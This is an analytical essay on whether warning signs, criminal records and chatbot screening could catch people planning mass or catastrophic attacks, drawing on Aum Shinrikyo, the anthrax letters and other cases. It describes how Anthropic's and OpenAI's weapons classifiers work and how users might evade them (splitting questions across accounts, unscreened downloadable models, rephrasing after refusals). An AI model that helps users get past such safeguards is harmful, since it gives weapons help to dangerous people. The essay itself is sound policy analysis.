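Four men killed 52 people on London's transport network on 7 July 2005. Early reports described the bombers as "clean skins", meaning recruits unknown to the police and intelligence services. Terrorist groups that know the authorities watch convicted criminals have reason to choose members without convictions, so a system that relies on criminal records will work worst against the most careful groups.

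The label was wrong for at least two of the four. In early 2004 officers from MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, watched Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer meet men who were plotting a fertiliser bomb attack. The officers heard them discuss raising money through fraud, but nothing about an attack of their own. This looked minor beside the plot the officers were trying to stop, and MI5 gave priority to people who seemed more dangerous. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2009 that this decision was reasonable given what MI5 knew at the time.

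The authorities had a much clearer warning about the man who blew up his motorhome in central Nashville on Christmas Day 2020, killing himself. In August 2019 his girlfriend had told police that he was building bombs in the motorhome. Officers went to his house, but nobody answered the door. They could see the motorhome behind a fence but could not see inside it. At their request, the FBI checked its records and found nothing about him, and the inquiry went no further.

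After the explosion, the head of Tennessee's state investigation bureau said the bomber had not been on its radar. That described only the bureau's own information and would be misleading about the case as a whole, because the bomber's girlfriend had told police about him, the weapon and the vehicle 16 months earlier. Police had come to her home that day because of fears for her safety, which may have made them less inclined to believe her.

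His record may not have helped her either, since his only reported arrest was on a marijuana charge in 1978. A criminal history can strengthen a warning, but the lack of a serious one should not weaken it much, since more than a third of the attackers the Secret Service studied had no criminal history. The agency's summary of the case describes only his last weeks, when he gave away his house and car, told a client he was retiring and mailed his conspiracy theories to others. Someone who read only that summary could conclude that the first signs came a month before the bombing.

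### How many attackers would such a system miss?

A system that received every threat and criminal charge in the public record, in time to act, would still miss attackers with no recorded threat or charge. The Secret Service published totals for each sign but not how many attackers had both, so its figures give only a range for the share with neither. The middle column of the table assumes that the two signs are unrelated.

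| What the system looks for | Lowest share missed | Share missed if the signs are unrelated | Highest share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any concern or concerning communication, or any criminal history | 0% | 9% | 24% |
| A threat to harm someone, or any criminal history | 0% | 21% | 36% |
| A threat to harm someone, or a violent charge | 20% | 36% | 58% |

The first two systems would miss the fewest attackers, but they would flag everyone with a criminal history, which includes about two in five men. The third is closer to something the police could use. Men who threaten people are probably also more likely to face violent charges, so the same attackers would often show both signs. Given that overlap, a reasonable estimate of the share missed is between 36% and 58%.

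This estimate assumes that the public record is complete. If some attackers made threats that researchers never found, a system that received those threats would miss fewer attackers than estimated. But many threats never reach anyone able to respond, and others arrive minutes before the attack, so a real system would miss more.

An AI company would do worse, because it has no criminal records and sees only what people type. If future attackers reveal as much to chatbots as the attackers the Secret Service studied revealed online, the company would miss at least 77% of them. Users might also tell a chatbot things they would once have kept in a diary. But even if all 40 attackers who left unseen journals, videos or notes had typed them into a chatbot, and none of them had also posted something concerning online, the company would have had material from only 82 of the 180 and missed the other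 54%. It could miss fewer by flagging research like Paddock's, but it would then have to investigate a great many people who only wanted to know how crowded a festival would be.

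## Would people planning a catastrophe show the same signs?

Very few people outside governments have tried to kill thousands, so nobody knows what share of them gave a warning. The nearest cases are the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters of 2001, the Rajneeshee poisonings of 1984 and the bombs of Theodore Kaczynski. Only Aum was a catastrophic actor in the strict sense. The other three cases killed eight people in total, and the Rajneeshees wanted to make voters ill rather than kill them. In most of the four cases, somebody noticed something wrong, often years ahead, but an AI company would have seen little of what they noticed.

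### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that his followers should bring it about. On 20 March 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), tens of thousands could easily have died if Aum had made purer sarin and spread it better.

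Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the group's crimes grew steadily worse. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret to avoid attention. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave the group. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 they drove trucks past parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, spraying a liquid they hoped contained botulinum toxin, but nobody fell ill.

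Aum shows escalation more clearly than any mass attacker in the earlier studies. But it spent almost no time on minor crime. It went from concealing a death to attempting mass murder in less than two years, with four killings in between.

Many people had suspicions about Aum. Families complained to the police in 1989 that it was kidnapping and assaulting recruits, and a follower tipped off the police about the Sakamotos' disappearance. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo reported a foul smell. Members had been spraying anthrax bacteria from the roof, apparently a harmless vaccine strain. Police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

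In June 1994 Aum released sarin in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a fraud case against it. Seven people died. The local police concentrated on a resident who kept chemicals at home. Other officers found links to Aum, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the national investigation. By early August they knew that a judge from Aum's case was among the casualties and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. On 16 November a police laboratory confirmed sarin residue in soil from near an Aum facility.

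The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reported the finding on its front page on 1 January 1995, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). That month an American analyst, Kyle Olson, described the Matsumoto attack as a dry run and predicted that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway.

The police delayed because they feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the military. Jurisdiction was also a problem, because only three prefectural forces could investigate Aum and none had the resources of the Tokyo police. The Tokyo police got their own case in February 1995, when Aum members abducted a notary's office manager who then died in captivity. They planned a raid for 22 March, but Aum attacked two days earlier, apparently to create a diversion. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so someone may have warned the group.

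More data would have added little by then, since the authorities had already had physical evidence of a chemical weapon for four months. An AI company might have helped earlier, because Aum's leading biologist had studied viruses and lacked practice with bacteria, so he would have had many questions for a chatbot. But Aum's members avoided ordering bacteria from official collections because investigators might trace the purchase, and the same worry would probably have kept them from using a monitored chatbot.

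### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

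No court tested the case, and his guilt remains in dispute. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Hanson, a forensic psychiatrist, warned that the suspect's distasteful behaviour would convince some readers of his psychological history that he was guilty. Everything that follows about him is evidence about people who plan catastrophes only if the FBI was right about his guilt.

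Ivins admitted that in the late 1970s and early 1980s he broke into houses belonging to a student sorority that had obsessed him since college, and stole its secret ritual book. He also admitted stealing a fellow researcher's laboratory notebooks. A therapist later testified that in 2000 he plotted revenge involving poison. That summer he wrote to a former colleague about "paranoid, delusional thoughts" that he could not control, and in March 2001 he told her that an earlier therapist had wanted him jailed.

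Mental health professionals knew about the threats and a colleague knew about the paranoia, but the army let him go on handling anthrax. Reynolds (2011) reported in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* that a panel of experts, appointed by a federal judge to study the case, decided that his history should have barred him from a security clearance and from dangerous pathogens. The panel found that information about his behaviour was "readily available in the medical record", according to Good Morning America. But he had left his illness off medical forms, and officials did not follow up.

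As with the Germanwings co-pilot, there was a simple remedy. The army could have taken away Ivins's access to anthrax. Early signs are therefore more useful for catching insiders than for catching strangers. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to describe a typical bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that such a profile exists.

The signs also pointed to the wrong man. Many people contacted the FBI about Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked with the same strain at the same laboratory. He seemed to know how to spread anthrax by post and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against it, but he was taking the antibiotic for a persistent infection. Investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the flask to which they had traced the spores.

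On 9 July 2008, Ivins told his therapy group that he had a bulletproof vest, a list of co-workers who had wronged him and a plan to get a gun from his son. The counsellor called the police the next morning, and they took him to hospital. The expert panel credited his commitment with preventing a mass shooting. If he did send the anthrax letters, he described a planned shooting in detail but apparently told nobody about the letters. This is only one case, and in 2008 he was expecting an indictment and was in a much worse state than when the letters were sent. Still, it suggests that someone who reveals a plan made in anger may not reveal a technical one.

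Ivins called the colleague his "secret sharer" and complained that there were things he couldn't tell anyone. Today such a man might well confide in a chatbot. The AI company might then see his distress, but his questions about anthrax would look like part of his job.

### The Rajneeshees and Kaczynski

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, had built a commune in Oregon and were fighting the county government over land use. In August 1984 two county commissioners visited the commune, drank water that members gave them and fell ill. In September and October members put salmonella in food at ten restaurants in the nearby town of The Dalles. They were rehearsing a plan to keep local people from voting in November. The attack made 751 people ill, but nobody died.

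Many residents suspected the commune, and a congressman accused it publicly in February 1985. Health officials had considered sabotage but blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, partly because nobody had claimed responsibility or made a demand. The truth came out a year after the attack, when Rajneesh fell out with his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and accused her and her circle of a series of crimes. Investigators then found a strain matching the outbreak in the commune's medical laboratory. An AI company would probably have noticed nothing, because a nurse asking how to grow a common food-poisoning bacterium sounds like someone doing laboratory work.

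Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. By his own account, he had been sabotaging machinery and buildings near his Montana cabin since 1975. His journals recorded a wish to kill that predated the sabotage. In 1966 he made an appointment with a university psychiatrist, but hid what was troubling him and left in a rage that the psychiatrist never learned about.

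Ted Kaczynski's family knew he hated modern technology, but not that he was violent. In September 1995 the Washington Post published his 35,000-word manifesto, and his brother David, prompted by David's wife, recognised the ideas and phrasing and went to the FBI. His writing identified him, but only after 17 years of bombing. An AI company would have seen nothing, because his cabin had no electricity and he kept his plans on paper.

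### How little four cases prove

All four cases had a precursor, if any earlier crime or alarming statement counts as one. If only 47% of such attackers had a precursor, there would still be a 5% chance that all four cases in a random sample had one (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). At the 5% level, four out of four is therefore compatible with a true share of just under half. To show by the same test that at least 90% of such attackers have precursors, a researcher would need 29 cases, all with precursors.

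Even the 47% lower bound relies on generous counting. If a sign counts only when somebody could have noticed it before the first attack, Kaczynski no longer counts as having shown one, and three cases out of four give a lower bound of about 25%. If only people who tried to kill thousands count, Aum is the only case left, and the lower bound is 5%.

The calculation also assumes a random sample, but these four cases were included because they are famous. Investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on the anthrax letters and interviewed Ivins about burglaries from 30 years earlier. A man who tried to make a toxin in his garage, failed and gave up would have left no case file to study, whether or not he had a criminal record.

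Larger collections of cases help less than one might expect from their size. W. Seth Carus, an American defence analyst, researched more than 270 alleged uses of biological agents by criminals and terrorists in the twentieth century, but many were threats or hoaxes, and others were attempts to poison one person. The University of Maryland's POICN database covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by groups and individuals. It is organised by incident, so a researcher would have to work out what each plotter had done before. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters.

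*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. No such attack has killed thousands. Perhaps few people want to carry one out, or perhaps many want to and can't. When AI makes these attacks easier, the risk would rise much more if the second explanation is right.

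### Does careful planning hide the signs?

Someone capable of a catastrophe probably has more skill, patience and discipline than most mass shooters, all of which help keep a plan secret. Roughly a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its attacks. Ordinary followers staffed the weapons plants, often without knowing what they were making, so few people knew enough to leak the plans. Each crime also implicated the members who took part, which made it harder for them to leave. Ivins posted parcels under false names and drove for hours to disguise where they came from.

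On the other hand, a large project takes years and leaves far more physical traces than a shooter who already owns a gun. Aum worked on biological and chemical weapons from 1990 to 1995, with a break, and may have produced 450 tonnes of its supposed botulinum liquid. It also bought a military helicopter from Russia. Two members pleaded guilty in Australia to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aeroplane, and others broke into a Mitsubishi factory to steal documents on weapons.

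But the traces were mostly physical or financial, so neighbours, suppliers and customs officers were much better placed to notice them than a company that sees text. They were also scattered, and any one of them could have had an innocent explanation. In Japan, the police forces that received them did not share what they knew.

In Peterson and colleagues' sample of shooters, extensive planners leaked their intent more often than the rest (65% against 40%, before any adjustment for other differences). This doesn't support the assumption that impulsive attackers are more likely to talk. Some people rely on that assumption when they hope that AI will make future attackers easier to catch by letting impulsive people attempt what only patient experts could do before.

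A better version of the argument is that unskilled people need more help. A novice has to ask about every stage of work that an expert could do without help, and each question gives the company another chance to notice. This advantage may shrink as AI improves. A system that cuts preparation from ten months to two weeks also leaves relatives and police much less time to see that something is wrong.

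### Who could attempt it?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled which actors are most likely to cause a biological disaster. They treated an attack as a series of independent steps that must all succeed. An actor's chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve with its power (roughly, its resources and ability). Weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones.

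A powerful actor is the likely culprit when the chain of steps is long, because a weak actor's small chances of success at each step multiply to almost nothing. But when the chain is short, the culprit is more likely to be a weak actor, because there are so many of them. The table illustrates this with invented figures, assuming a million weak actors for each powerful one and a 90% chance that the powerful actor succeeds at each step.

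| Steps needed | Weak successes per powerful one, if weak actors have a 10% chance at each step | The same, with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 27 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 11,000 |

Doubling a weak actor's chance of success at each of ten steps makes overall success about a thousand times more likely. AI that helps a little with every step could therefore matter more than AI that helps a lot with one. But real steps differ in difficulty, and in the model the hardest one then limits an actor most. Advice on the other nine steps helps little if the actor can't do that one.

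For biological weapons, the hardest step may be practical laboratory work. In the CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary who led a study of Aum, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Aum's record fits this, since its chemists made sarin that killed people, while its biological attacks failed repeatedly, probably because the group never obtained a dangerous strain. In a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, novices with access to AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete a full set of laboratory tasks than novices using the internet alone. Today's models are much stronger, so that result is only limited reassurance.

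*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that many people and groups would cause a catastrophe if they could, and that the main obstacle has been a lack of access to technology, which AI could greatly widen. The post recommends limits on what AI systems will reveal about biology, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and more spending on intelligence. If the post is right, there will be more catastrophic actors in future, and more of their attempts will succeed. They will also look more like today's mass attackers than Aum did, so findings about leakage will transfer better to them.

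### Screening for weapons science

AI companies already look for people seeking help with weapons of mass destruction. They judge whether the requested information is dangerous, regardless of who is asking, so the method has little to do with warning signs.

Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make such weapons. Its "constitutional classifiers" are programs trained on artificial examples, which the company generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One checks what the user asks, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. In a test of 10,000 synthetic attempts to trick an earlier model into giving forbidden answers, the classifiers reduced the success rate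 from 86% to 4.4%. They focused at first on biological weapons, which Anthropic considered the greatest danger, although Aum had succeeded with chemical ones.

OpenAI introduced a comparable system for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and described it again in the GPT-5 system card that August. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology. A slower reasoning model then checks the content against a list of threats to determine whether to block it. OpenAI may also suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

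Blocking an answer is much easier to justify than reporting a person. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version of its classifiers that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. On a service that handles a billion exchanges a day, that would be 500,000 refusals, nearly all to harmless people. A student whose question is refused loses a few minutes, but sending all of those users to human reviewers, let alone the police, would be absurd. A refusal works even if nobody finds out which users were dangerous, so it avoids the base-rate problem that defeats attempts to identify attackers.

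Screening also has gaps. Companies want to serve legitimate biologists, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged to give vetted researchers fuller access. Ivins, who had a government post and a career in anthrax vaccines, would have been a strong candidate for that access. A patient user could spread innocent-looking questions over several accounts, or use a downloadable model with no screening. And after a refusal, as after a ban, the user knows to try elsewhere. To stop the person as well as withhold the answer, a company needs to investigate the few users who keep rephrasing a dangerous request after several refusals.

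### From petty misuse to a catastrophic plan

None of this screening depends on first catching users for fraud or harassment. No AI company appears to have published a case in which minor misuse led investigators to a plan for mass killing, and such a case would be worth publicising. A few cases outside AI come close.

The best example is the case of William Krar, a Texan with links to militia groups. In January 2002 he posted a package of forged identity cards to a man in New Jersey, but it went to the wrong address, and the family who opened it told the police. The FBI searched his property in April 2003 and found a sodium cyanide weapon, bombs, machine guns and about half a million rounds of ammunition. He pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon. Advocates of self-selection policing hope for discoveries like this, but this one depended on a postal mistake and came 15 months after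 it, and investigators never established that Krar had a target or a plan.

In autumn 1990 the police unknowingly interrupted Aum's preparations for mass murder. They arrested three of its leaders for fraudulently buying the land on which the group was building a chemical weapons plant. According to one senior member, Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive its biological programme until 1992.

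Bleek uses this pattern to support a "broken windows" approach to terrorism, in which a firm response to early crimes makes later ones less likely. He also warns against generalising from such an unusual group. The arrests worked for a time because Aum had buildings that a raid would expose. A user whom a company bans for fraud has no reason to expect a police raid and can open another account the same day.
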